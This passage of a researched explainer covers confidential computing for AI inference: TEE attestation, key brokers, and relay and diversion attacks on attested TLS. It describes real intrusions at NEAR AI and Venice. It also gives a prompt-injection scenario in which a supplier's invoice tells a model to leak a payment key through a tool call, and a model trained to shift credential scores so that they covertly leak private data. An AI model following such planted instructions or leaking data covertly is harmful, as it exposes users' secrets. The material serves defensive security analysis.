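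Even that didn't prevent an intrusion. NEAR AI serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control route for updating a model's weights. Anyone who can reach the route can send data that SGLang will run as code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect the route, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's proxy was supposed to block outside requests, but it had a bug. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker got a request past the proxy and ran malicious code inside the TEE, where the prompts are readable.

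The hardware worked as designed throughout. The measurement described the software NEAR AI had started, and that software was vulnerable. teemoon had reported the missing password in August and noted in September that the proxy was the only protection. But teemoon missed the bug in the proxy and didn't realise that the route could run code.

Debugging settings are easier to check but just as dangerous, because they can switch the protection off. Phala's developer mode did this on the server that an attacker breached, though the attacker also had to get through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller says that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that Phala was sending customers' traffic through software in this mode. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* also found that the production system included a helper program of the kind that lets a host send commands to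 a virtual machine.

A gateway can also get around the encryption without decrypting the prompt. Venice sends a customer's prompt to the TEE as ciphertext, but the key for encrypting the answer is in a header that Venice's server rewrites on every request. KTibow, a security researcher, pointed out that an insider could replace that key with their own and read the answer. The insider could also add an instruction to repeat everything said so far, then decrypt the model's reply to read the conversation. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

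The company must check that the encryption protects everything that affects where the answer goes, including the reply key. Other flaws let an attacker divert a connection to a different machine even though the attestation quote is genuine, or reuse an old quote if it contains no nonce.

An auditor also needs a list of every address the program can connect to, because the TEE doesn't restrict where the program sends data. In the chain Bednar traced, the first TEE decrypts the prompt and passes it to a second, which passes it to a machine with the GPU. Each hop is safe only if the sender checks the next machine's attestation before connecting. Bednar verified the chain as far as the second TEE, but did not verify the machine that runs the model.

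Logging needs the same attention, because server software often saves requests to help engineers find faults. A line of code that writes a failed prompt to a log outside the TEE would expose the prompt to the host, and the quote would still pass verification because that line is part of the measured program. One reason Cohere gives for publishing its software is that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or export customers' data. Error reports and performance monitoring data also need checking, since either may contain pieces of a prompt.

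Few companies could do all this themselves. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala and NEAR AI, which zkSecurity did in 2025. zkSecurity recommended further audits of parts it hadn't reviewed, including the key management system. Miller also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty programme for this software. Another of Miller's guides, *Auditing a project*, suggests reducing the work by separating a shared platform, which auditors examine once, from the short program each developer adds. That would help with custom code, but a mistake in the platform would then affect every project that uses it.

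Despite these failures, private inference is easier to check than a promise of zero retention. Volunteers could find the flaws at Venice and NEAR AI because the providers had published code and evidence, whereas a customer of an ordinary provider has nothing to inspect. But until somebody has checked the whole path, the company should treat a valid quote as a reason to investigate further before it sends its most sensitive documents.

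### The model can still reveal what it reads

Suppose the company checks everything and finds no gap. The host then cannot read the prompt, but the model still reads all of it, including the payment key if the employee pastes it in again.

A fraudulent supplier can then attack the model without attacking the TEE. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to put the key in a payment's reference field, or in the URL of a web page the supplier controls. If the model follows the instruction, the program inside the TEE encrypts the tool call and sends it to the company's agent, which carries it out. The supplier gets the key even though every part of the system does what its source code specifies.

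The company therefore still needs a credential broker for the payment key. A broker can't withhold the invoices, but private inference hides them from the host. Using both would expose much less than using either alone, although a manipulated agent could still request a bad payment or send the contents of one supplier's invoice to another supplier.

Published code also lets an auditor see what the attested program adds to a customer's prompt, which an ordinary provider's customers can't check. But the attestation quote describes only the machine that answered, so it can't rule out a second copy of the model running elsewhere with a stolen key in its context.

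### Letting out only a narrow answer

Restricting a model's output can limit what it reveals. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which a model in a TEE reads private data and issues only a credential, a signed statement about what it found. In one of their examples, Bob runs a bill-payment service and doesn't want to show anyone its source code. Alice wants to know that the service deletes customers' card numbers. The model reads the code, and Alice receives a statement that the version it reviewed deletes them.

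The system issues a credential as follows.

1. The user checks evidence that covers the program, its configuration and the TEE's public key.
2. The user encrypts a request to that key. It contains the data sources, any login details they need, and the user's own public key.
3. The program confirms that each source is on the approved list for this credential, logs in and fetches the documents. The sources don't have to change anything, because the program connects to them as an ordinary customer would.
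4. It puts the documents, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, into fixed places in a fixed prompt and runs the model: *y* = LLM(prompt[*x*₁, …, *xₙ*]).
5. It signs a credential containing the result, *y*, with a record of the configuration and the sources, and encrypts it for the user. Anyone the user later shows it to can check the signature and the attestation without contacting the TEE.

This design also works as a broker. The program gives the login details only to the part that fetches documents and keeps them out of the prompt, so the model reads a bank statement without receiving the bank password. The list of approved sources stops a user from redirecting the program to an address it shouldn't reach.

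Breckenridge and colleagues define privacy as revealing nothing about the data beyond what follows from the model's output and the public configuration. They prove formally that the protocol meets this definition if the TEE is secure. The definition permits any leak that fits inside the output, so the privacy it guarantees depends heavily on the output's size.

If *y* can take only *K* values, it can reveal at most log₂ *K* bits per credential. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3. A manipulated model would need at least 78 such scores to pass on a 256-bit payment key, whereas an unrestricted reply could contain the whole key in 64 characters. The limit applies to each credential, so the company would also have to restrict how many it issues from the same data. The limit assumes that the model can't signal in another way, such as by varying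 how long it takes.

Leaking a single bit is enough to expose some secrets. Another of the paper's examples is a credential, based on years of purchases, showing that a shopper knows a lot about espresso equipment. Whoever chooses the model could train it in advance to change the result slightly, perhaps giving a 7 instead of an 8, if the history includes an embarrassing purchase. Anyone who knew the code would then learn about the purchase from a credential that looked normal. Attestation wouldn't expose this, because a hash of the weights identifies the model but doesn't reveal what it was trained to do.

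The researchers tried such attacks on a product-expertise credential, using real Amazon purchase data. Requiring every output to have a valid form greatly reduced what a specially trained model could leak. They expect credentials with richer outputs to leak more and describe their results as a lower bound on what stronger attacks could achieve.

They also tested whether a user could earn a misleading credential. Cheating cost money because the purchases had to be real, but a modest budget still raised the score noticeably. The TEE guarantees that the documents came from Amazon and that the chosen model processed them, but it can't rule out purchases made just to raise the score.

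The prototype runs on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, and has issued credentials from live financial, health, email and code sources. Google's platform supplies a Google-signed token instead of Intel's original quote, so anyone who relies on these credentials also relies on Google. The researchers also assume that no attacker has physical access to the machine.

The company could use the same approach for part of its work. A model in a TEE could compare each invoice with its contract and return only "match" or "no match". A hidden instruction in the invoice could then extract at most one bit through the answer, though a fraudster would probably rather use that bit to get a false "match". An agent that writes to suppliers or searches the web can't be limited to those two answers, so anything in its prompt may end up in a message to someone else.

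## Releasing keys only to attested machines

To run its own signing program on a rented server, the company has to get the payment key to that program. Earlier, its software did this by checking one quote and sending one key. But servers restart and cloud software moves programs between machines, so somebody has to be ready to repeat the check at any hour, for every machine and every key. Companies usually leave this to a key broker, a service that checks each quote against a policy and releases a key only if the quote passes.

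Unlike a credential broker, a key broker gives the key itself to the attested program, which has it from then on. The company should therefore release the payment key to a small signing program rather than to the software that assembles the model's context.

### One key through NVIDIA's architecture

Engineers have built most of these systems to protect model weights from whoever runs the servers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the server operator, in turn, can't be sure that anyone else's software is harmless.

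NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, a blueprint for such systems, uses Kubernetes, the software with which many companies spread programs over a cluster of machines. Kubernetes groups programs into pods. An open-source project called Confidential Containers starts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows a key through 12 steps, which come down to these:

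1. The model provider builds and signs the serving program, encrypts the weights with a key, *K*, and sets the conditions for releasing *K*. The encrypted weights can then sit on anyone's disk.
2. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the servers register reference values, the measurements that a correct machine should produce. These cover the virtual machine, its settings, the serving program and the state of the GPU.
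3. Kubernetes picks a server with suitable hardware, and the pod starts inside a confidential virtual machine, which the hardware measures.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests *K* from the key broker, gets a fresh nonce, and collects evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the programs.
5. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which checks it against the reference values.
6. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the broker sends *K* over an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
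7. The serving program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The broker, the attestation service and the store of reference values are parts of an open-source package called Trustee. By default, Trustee refuses any client that hasn't presented valid evidence from a TEE. The practice exercise in NVIDIA's *Attestation* is meant to end in a refusal, because the test client can produce only fake evidence.

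The evidence in step 4 also has to cover the virtual machine's settings. In Meta's system, one line in an unmeasured file could have loaded malicious code. kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a cloud operator's account of building a similar system, explains how Confidential Containers avoids this. One settings file lists what the host may request of the virtual machine, which signatures a program needs before it can start, and where to find the broker. The file's hash is part of the attested evidence. If an administrator edits the file to let the host run commands inside the virtual machine, the machine still starts, but its evidence no longer matches and the broker withholds the key.

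The settings must also stop the host from changing the rules later. Otherwise, the host could start the machine with strict settings, obtain the key, relax the rules and then run its command.

### What each condition keeps out

A release policy is a conjunction, meaning that every condition has to hold. With ∧ for "and", a broker releases *K* only if

*S* ∧ *F* ∧ *M* ∧ *N* ∧ *P*

The table gives the five conditions and an example of what would get through without each one.

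| Condition | What it requires | What would get through without it |
|---|---|---|
| *S*: signature | The signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer | A quote that the host wrote itself, using a measurement copied from a public list |
| *F*: firmware | The firmware is at least as new as a set minimum | A genuine chip with a known flaw that lets the host read protected memory |
| *M*: measurement | The measurement is on the approved list | A program that the host wrote to print the key, running in a genuine TEE |
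| *N*: nonce | The quote contains the number that the broker just sent | An old quote from a machine that an attacker has since broken into |
| *P*: permission | This program may have this key | An approved invoice reader that requests the payment key |

If the program uses a GPU, the broker needs to check the GPU's signature, firmware and state as well. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects certificates that the manufacturer has revoked and machines with security features switched off.

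As kvant.cloud points out, without reference values every correctly signed attestation report would be equally valid, including one from a machine with a modified operating system. In most deployments, keeping those values up to date takes more effort than writing the policy.

The nonce matters less if the broker encrypts *K* to the public key in the quote. A host that replays last month's quote then gets a message that only last month's program could decrypt. The nonce is still necessary, because an attacker who had since extracted that program's private key could otherwise use the old quote to obtain *K* long after the original machine had gone.

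The makers of C8s, a confidential version of Kubernetes, found the permission check harder to build than they expected. C8s can run a whole server as one confidential virtual machine that hosts many pods. The hardware measures the server's software at launch, before anyone knows which pods will run there. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two pods on such a server have the same attestation, so a broker that relied on attestation alone would let any pod fetch any other pod's secrets.

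C8s gives each workload an identity based on what it actually runs, including its start-up options. It doesn't take a pod's identity from Kubernetes' central control software because it assumes that an attacker may control that software. A pod that runs the right program with different options can get the encrypted weights but not the key. The options matter because they can, for example, turn on detailed logging.

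### Keeping the plaintext key with its owner

A broker that stores keys is a tempting target because one break-in could expose them all. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a default arrangement in which the owner keeps the plaintext key and the broker only approves each delivery.

1. The pod generates a pair of encryption keys in its TEE and gets a quote that covers the public half.
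2. The broker checks the machine's measurement and firmware, the program's hash, and whether this program may have this secret.
3. If all of these pass, the broker forwards the quote and the public key to a deposit service, which the customer runs and which holds the secret.
4. The deposit service verifies the quote for itself, encrypts the secret to the pod's public key, and returns the ciphertext.
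5. The broker passes the ciphertext to the pod, which decrypts it inside the TEE.

The company could run the deposit service on its own machine. It would then see every request for the payment key and could refuse any of them. The broker would handle only ciphertext.

Asad and colleagues conclude that someone who took over the broker would not get the secret. That depends on what the deposit service checks. In their design, it verifies the quote against the manufacturer's root of trust, but this alone confirms only that the hardware is genuine. If the company let the broker choose the program, an attacker who controlled the broker could start their own program in a genuine TEE and forward its quote, and the deposit service would encrypt the payment key to that program. The company should therefore keep its own list of approved measurements. Where several pods share one confidential virtual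 machine, the list isn't enough, because the hardware's quote doesn't cover the individual pod and the company has to rely on C8s to identify it.

Many cloud key-management services can release a key to an authenticated client but can't encrypt it to a public key that a pod has just generated. As a fallback for customers who use these services, the C8s broker proves its own identity to the customer's service by attestation, receives the plaintext key, and passes it to the pod over an encrypted connection. It doesn't store the key, but an attacker inside the broker could read every key that passed through until somebody noticed.

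Asad and colleagues consider this system suitable for some secrets, including signing keys. They recommend keeping most long-lived credentials in an ordinary secrets manager, behind a proxy that gives access only to attested pods. Their paper describes a design but reports no experiments on it.

### Protecting the model from the customer

In the payment example, the company owns the secret and someone else owns the server. A model provider has the reverse problem when a customer wants to run the provider's confidential model on the customer's own machines. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for this case called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Help Net Security that WCM "protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

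A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the serving programs that may unlock them and the hardware evidence those programs must present. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the broker sends a single-use challenge, checks the evidence, and encrypts the key so that only the attested program can read it.

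The broker also decides in advance which manifest it will accept. Otherwise a customer could write a manifest that approved their own program, sign it with keys they had generated themselves, and send it with the request.

C8s lets the owner keep the plaintext key, whereas WCM's broker encrypts the key and so must have access to it. A builder who lets another company act as custodian trusts that company with the key. The custodian can't alter the manifest without the builder's signature, but if it is dishonest, it could ignore the manifest and use the key directly.

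OPAQUE publishes 91 test cases for the standard, in four conformance levels with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. The cases cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of models derived from the original. OPAQUE's own software passes all 91. But the tests use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. The results give good reason to believe that the software follows its own rules, but the tests would miss a mistake in how it handles evidence from a real chip.

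The public demonstration tests even less. The broker released the key when Siddique gave it an approved measurement, and refused when given a changed one because it wasn't on the manifest's list. The broker and workload ran in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration didn't load any weights, start a TEE or deliver a key in encrypted form. It therefore tested the *M* in the policy, but not whether the broker could detect a false signature on real hardware.

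OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This evidence is more relevant, though a builder would still want to repeat the test on the customer's machines.

WCM's task is harder because those machines are in the customer's building. A large cloud company has little reason to take a server apart to steal one payment key, but a customer with a valuable model in its own data centre might find it worthwhile. Researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Someone who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge quotes that the broker can't distinguish from genuine ones.

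WCM does little to protect the customer's own secrets, but a customer that runs the model on its own network can at least block the serving program from sending documents elsewhere.

### After the key has left

Suppose the company's attested server fails on a Friday, and an engineer adds an exception to the policy so that an ordinary server can sign payments over the weekend. Releasing a key to an unattested host discloses the key, since the host can copy it. When the company removes the exception on Monday, it should also replace the key.

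Removing a machine or program from the approved list only prevents later releases of the key. A program that already has the key keeps it, and a stolen copy works until the payment service stops accepting it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case in which foreign attackers used one stolen signing key to forge login tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

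The company can at least make a stolen payment key useless by replacing it, but a model provider can't do the same with stolen weights, because a thief with a decrypted copy no longer needs a key.

An approved program can also expose the key without any thief breaking in. It might write the key to a log while recording a failed payment, or send it to another server as part of a backup. As Siddique points out, a program with an approved export function still has that function after attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several such cases from the architecture's protection:

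- a malicious program from the model provider
- vulnerable code inside the confidential pod
- an application that logs the data it handles
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, which leak information through timing and other traces of the processor's activity
- physical attacks

As with any TEE, the server operator can also still stop the payments.

A compromised administrator is especially dangerous because they don't have to attack the TEE. An administrator who can edit the reference values can add the hash of a program that prints the payment key, then run that program in a genuine TEE. One who can edit the release policy can assign the key to a different approved program. In both cases the broker works correctly but sends the key to the wrong program.

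In NVIDIA's flow, the server operator helps register the reference values, even though the architecture is meant to keep the key from that operator. NVIDIA gives final ownership of those values to a separate key-release authority, which by default has no part in running the servers. But this separation protects the key only if the authority checks what the operator submits, ideally by building the programs and computing the hashes itself.

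C8s relies on its operator to sign the list of approved programs. Anyone who verifies the broker can see only the list it is enforcing and the previous one. An insider could add a malicious program to the list, collect the key, and then hide the entry by publishing two more lists without it. Asad and colleagues plan a permanent public log to close this gap.

The broker needs protection too. C8s runs its broker in a TEE, and the operator verifies the broker by hand when setting up the cluster. The rest of the system depends on that check. kvant.cloud runs Trustee on a separate IBM system that its own administrators can't access, so an administrator who controls the cluster doesn't also control the verifier.

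An old version of a program can still obtain the key if it stays on the approved list. Suppose version 4 of the signing program has a bug that leaks the key, and version 5 fixes it. The company approves both during the update so that payments don't stop, then forgets to remove version 4. A host that kept a copy can start version 4, answer a fresh nonce and receive the key. All five conditions hold, because version 4 is still approved and the nonce proves only that the quote is recent. The company has to take version 4 off the list as soon as version 5 is running everywhere and, if a host could have exploited the bug, replace the key.

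Old policies can come back in the same way. Last year's manifest still has valid signatures, so a broker that accepted any correctly signed manifest could enforce last year's list. WCM's broker avoids this as long as somebody updates which manifest it uses.

### Short-lived keys and repeated attestation

A broker can limit how long a decision stays in effect by issuing credentials that expire. In C8s, each pod has a certificate that identifies it to other pods and lasts for hours. To renew it, the pod must attest again. If the company has since removed the program from the list or raised the minimum firmware version, the renewal fails, and the other pods stop accepting the pod once its certificate expires. C8s has no other way to revoke a certificate.

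The delay can be as long as the certificate's lifetime. With four-hour certificates, a pod that renewed one minute before the company withdrew its approval would keep its access for another 3 hours and 59 minutes. If withdrawals came at random times, the average delay would be about two hours.

Checking more often shortens the delay, but TEE hardware can sign only a limited number of quotes, so C8s can't attest for every connection. For outside clients, the broker instead signs the current time, and the attested machine puts that signature into a new quote. Nobody could have predicted the signature, so the machine must have produced the quote after the broker signed the time. Clients can then accept the same quote for a few minutes without each sending a nonce.

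Repeated attestation detects a program that the company no longer approves, but it often misses an approved program that an attacker has taken over. When the intruder ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE, a new quote would have had the same launch measurement as the old one. A broker would therefore have renewed the machine's access, and the intruder could have obtained any key in its memory.

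Expiry also works only if someone enforces it. The pods in C8s check the dates on each other's certificates, but an ordinary payment key has no date on it. If the broker releases the same payment key every four hours, a stolen copy keeps working. The company needs a payment service that accepts a new signing key each day and rejects the old one, so that a thief has at most a day to use a stolen key. Most organisations replace signing keys far less often. According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the US guidance recommends using a signing key for no more than 90 days in high-impact systems and for less than a year in others. Revoking a token everywhere isn't always possible, according to the same guidance, when services can validate it without checking a central list.

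WCM relies on the attested program to enforce expiry. The program must renew its authorisation on schedule, and if it misses a renewal it must stop serving the model and wipe its key. A customer can't remove this rule from the program without changing the measurement. But an attacker who has taken control of the running program can ignore the rule, and a program that gets the time from its host may not detect that the deadline has passed. Siddique adds that the reference software can record that it has wiped a key, but this record doesn't prove the key has gone from the server's memory.

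Short lifetimes also make everyone more dependent on the broker. If C8s's broker goes down, running pods continue until their certificates expire, but new pods can't join. Under WCM, the model on the customer's own servers shuts down if the custodian stops renewing authorisation, whether because of a breach, a billing dispute or a power cut.

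## Relay attacks on attested connections

Before a key broker sends a key, it must verify that the program described in the quote is the one at the other end of the connection. Otherwise an attacker can present another machine's genuine quote and receive the key.

Most encrypted connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects websites. Attested TLS adds a quote so that a client can check which program it has reached. Private inference services and key brokers need such connections. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several ways of adding the quote don't tie it firmly enough to the connection.

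### A genuine quote from another machine

A relay attack could begin when the company's software tries to connect to its signing program on a rented server and an attacker on the network answers instead. The server's host is well placed to do this because it carries all the server's traffic. The attacker passes the company's nonce to the real program, gets a genuine quote, and passes it back. The signature, firmware, measurement and nonce are all correct, but the company's software has set up its encryption with the attacker, who can read the payment key when it arrives.

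*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warns that a compromised machine could pass off another machine's properties as its own. The paper's design, RA-TLS, guards against this by adding information to the server's certificate that ties the quote to the connection.

The company's original exchange for releasing its payment key had a similar safeguard, because the quote contained a hash of the program's public key. This works only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE. An attacker who gets that key can use the quote to pose as the program.

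### Three levels of binding

A quote that includes a value dependent on the connection's own secrets can be tied more firmly to that connection. TLS 1.3, the current version, creates these secrets in stages during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection.

1. The client picks a random number, *x*, and sends *g*ˣ. The server picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Each can now compute the shared secret *g*ˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two messages can't.
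2. Both sides combine *g*ˣʸ with those first messages to derive handshake-traffic keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the conversation so far with the matching private key. In the designs that Sardar's group studied, the quote arrives at this stage.
4. Both sides derive application-traffic keys from *g*ˣʸ and all the handshake messages up to the server's last one. These keys encrypt everything that follows.

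Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, define a level of binding for each kind of secret.

| Level | Secret that the quote is tied to | What the secret protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret, *g*ˣʸ | Nothing directly, but the other keys derive from it |
| 2 | The client's handshake-traffic key | The client's last handshake message |
| 3 | The client's application-traffic key | Everything the client sends after the handshake |

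They state the requirement for each level in the same form. Let *e* be the quote, *s* the client's secret when it accepts *e*, and *s*′ the TEE's secret when it produces *e*. The binding holds if

Accept(*e*, *s*) ∧ Produce(*e*, *s*′) ⇒ *s* = *s*′

In a relay attack, the client shares one secret with the attacker and the TEE has a different one, so the condition fails. The researchers proved that level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1.

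The company needs level 3 because the payment key is encrypted with the application-traffic key. The client's handshake-traffic key encrypts only the client's last handshake message, which contains nothing the company wants to hide. That key is also derived before the server has authenticated itself, so a quote tied to it covers the first message from each side but not the certificate and signature that follow. The application-traffic key also depends on that certificate and signature.

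### Seven methods in ProVerif

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet analysed intra-handshake attestation, in which the TEE produces its quote during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that explores what an attacker who controls the network could do with a protocol's messages. ProVerif treats the encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so any attack it finds comes from the protocol's design. The researchers also considered what would happen if the server's private key leaked.

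Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven choices of what to put in the part of the quote that the program can fill in. They give the results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In the table, the early exporter is a value that TLS derives from the client's first message.

| What the quote includes | Highest level reached |
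|---|---|
| A random number that TLS already uses | None |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None |
| The server's public key | None |
| The attestation nonce and the public key | None |
| The early exporter | 1 |
| The early exporter and the attestation nonce | 1 |
| The early exporter, the attestation nonce and the public key | 1 |

The researchers also designed a method of their own, which changes the message containing the server's signature. It reached level 2.

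None of the methods reached level 3, because the TEE sends its quote before the application-traffic key exists. Sardar and colleagues suspect that no method can reach level 3 within the handshake without further assumptions, but they haven't proved this for every possible design. Their model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself and the two sides don't already share a key.

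The vulnerable designs were already in use. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp's AI features, originally put only the TLS random number in the quote. Contrast, made by the German company Edgeless Systems, put the attestation nonce and the public key in the quote, as did Cocos AI, an open-source system that lets several parties compute on their combined data inside TEEs. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) attributes this to the auditors not using formal methods such as ProVerif.

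### How serious is the flaw?

The flaw in Cocos AI is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to the record reproduced by OpenCVE (2026), an attacker must first extract the server's ephemeral private key. They might do this through physical access, side channels, or a transient execution attack, which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

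That requirement is hard to meet because Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, and the attacker has to extract it before the client times out. The record rates the attack as highly complex, and an assessment added the day after publication listed no known exploitation.

Sardar and colleagues nevertheless write in their draft that intra-handshake attestation fails "even without physical access". This contradicts the record less than it seems to, because software running on the same machine can carry out some side-channel and transient execution attacks. A key can also leak if an operator supplies it to the TEE from outside, or if the program has a bug. It may even be guessable, since some AMD processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success (CVE-2025-62626). The researchers don't claim that this flaw produced a weak key in any attested TLS system.

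The attacker may not need a key if the quote includes only a nonce. The relay that the researchers describe against Meta's original design involves no stolen key, so the requirement for one in the Cocos AI record doesn't necessarily apply there. Two later advisories for Cocos AI, each scored 9.1, describe errors in how it checked quotes. In one, its AMD version could accept a quote even if the field that should tie it to the connection was empty. Fixing that error wouldn't remove the weakness in the design, but the error may make an attack much easier.

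Sardar and colleagues list 14 published scores as evidence against intra-handshake attestation, but these aren't 14 independent failures of the idea. Three are for the original Cocos AI flaw, and seven are for software from one company, Privasys. Another is for Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which is a different problem from tying a quote to a connection.

They also compare the 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware flaws and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two physical attacks on the same list have no score. A severity score also doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

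In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that one protocol construction failed, not TEE hardware or remote attestation. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but the researchers' own work supports the argument. They assume the hardware is sound, and their relay attacks use a genuine quote. Engineers can therefore repair the protocol without replacing the chips. Until they do, a customer using a vulnerable connection can still send a secret to the wrong machine.

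In *TLS and TEEs*, the Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept that their protocol depended entirely on the private key staying secret, but point out that an attacker normally has to break the TEE's isolation to get it. An attacker who can read all of the TEE's memory could also wait for the payment key to arrive and copy it. The flaw therefore matters most when an attacker can get the connection's private key but can't read the rest of the TEE's memory.

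### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers recommend post-handshake attestation, in which the client asks for a quote after completing the handshake. By then both sides have their application-traffic keys. TLS also provides an exporter, a function that lets both ends of a connection compute the same value from the connection's secrets. Unlike the early exporter, this one uses secrets that depend on the completed exchange with the server.

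Cocos AI adopted this approach in version 0.9.0, which CoCoS's *Release Notes — v0.9.0* date to March 27, 2026, the day after the CVE record appeared. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain the new exchange:

1. The client and the program complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake.
2. The client sends a fresh nonce, *n*, over the encrypted connection.
3. The program computes *E* = Exporter(label, *n*) and requests a quote containing H(*pk* ‖ *E*), where *pk* is its public key and ‖ means "joined to".
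4. The client computes *E* from its own end of the connection and checks that the quote contains the same hash.

The company's software would send the payment key only after step 4. A relay attacker has one connection to the company and another to the TEE, and the two give different values of *E*. The TEE's quote would match the connection to the TEE but not the one to the company, even if the attacker had stolen the private key that matches *pk*.

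Oina and Miladinovic claim level 2 for this design, while Sardar and colleagues believe post-handshake attestation can reach level 3. There is good reason to expect level 3, because TLS 1.3 derives the exporter's secret and the application-traffic keys from the same underlying secret and handshake messages. A formal analysis of the finished protocol would be stronger evidence than either estimate.

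With the new order, the connection can carry data before the client has checked the quote, so the client has to hold back anything sensitive until the check passes. But the client can also ask for a new quote later without opening a new connection, which suits an agent that stays connected for hours.

Some engineers at the IETF have proposed combining a quote during the handshake with further quotes afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the first quote adds complexity but no security properties beyond those of post-handshake attestation. The IETF now has a working group for attested connections, SEAT, which Sardar (2026) reports is the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter.

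Privasys responded by switching two of its software libraries from attestation during the handshake to attestation afterwards on September 4. Meta changed its specification so that the quote includes an attestation nonce and the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues still considered the revised specification vulnerable in September, because Cocos AI had used the same combination. They said the same of Contrast.

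Van Lare instead recommends that the company first attest each TEE and then give it a shared secret. The two ends of each connection authenticate with that secret, so an impostor without it can't join. But the company still has to deliver the secret to the right TEE, so the quote must be tied to that delivery. C8s does this by encrypting the secret to a public key in the quote. Anyone who later extracts the shared secret could still impersonate the program.

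*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes putting a hash of *g*ʸ, the server's contribution to the shared secret, in the quote. The client has already received *g*ʸ, so it can compute the hash itself. A stolen certificate key wouldn't be enough for a relay, because the attacker would also need *y*. The design doesn't change the server's application or its TLS software, but it must confirm that *g*ʸ belongs to a live connection on the attested machine. Sardar and colleagues may not accept this as a full solution, because they maintain that a quote must include a shared secret to prevent relays, and *g*ʸ is public.

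### The right program on the wrong machine

Relay attacks are easy to confuse with diversion attacks, which Sardar's group described in an earlier paper. In a diversion attack, the company's connection ends at the program described in the quote, but on a different machine than the company intended. In a relay attack, the quote comes from a machine other than the one at the end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, for example, describes the problem as diversion but then cites the seven failed defences against relays.

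A connection can be diverted when attestation replaces the usual check of a server's identity. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a public key to a name, such as a website's address. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol that send a quote in place of that certificate. The client learns which program is running but not whose server it is on.

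Diverting a connection to another machine may do no harm if every machine running the program is equally safe. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only when it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. For example, the company may have chosen a provider with a guarded data centre, but an attacker could divert its connection to a server in a garage. Post-handshake attestation wouldn't reveal the switch, because the quote would match the connection.

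OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) explains that older versions of Contrast accepted a valid quote from any machine with the expected software and firmware. An attacker who could intercept network traffic and extract secrets from one TEE machine in their possession could therefore impersonate a Contrast service running elsewhere. The flaw has a severity score of 7.4.

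Each processor has its own identifier, so a client can reject such quotes by accepting only those from particular processors. It then needs a trustworthy list of the processors its provider owns, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked where a client would get one.

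## Forged attestations and the question of who holds the machine

Relay and diversion attacks use a quote from genuine hardware running the right program, but an attacker can instead forge one. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone who owns a suitable server can extract its attestation key with less than $1,000 of equipment and then sign false quotes on any computer. A list of known processors would also help against such forgeries.

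The attack requires physical access to a server, so it matters who has machine custody, meaning physical control of the server. An ordinary quote doesn't prove who has custody.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

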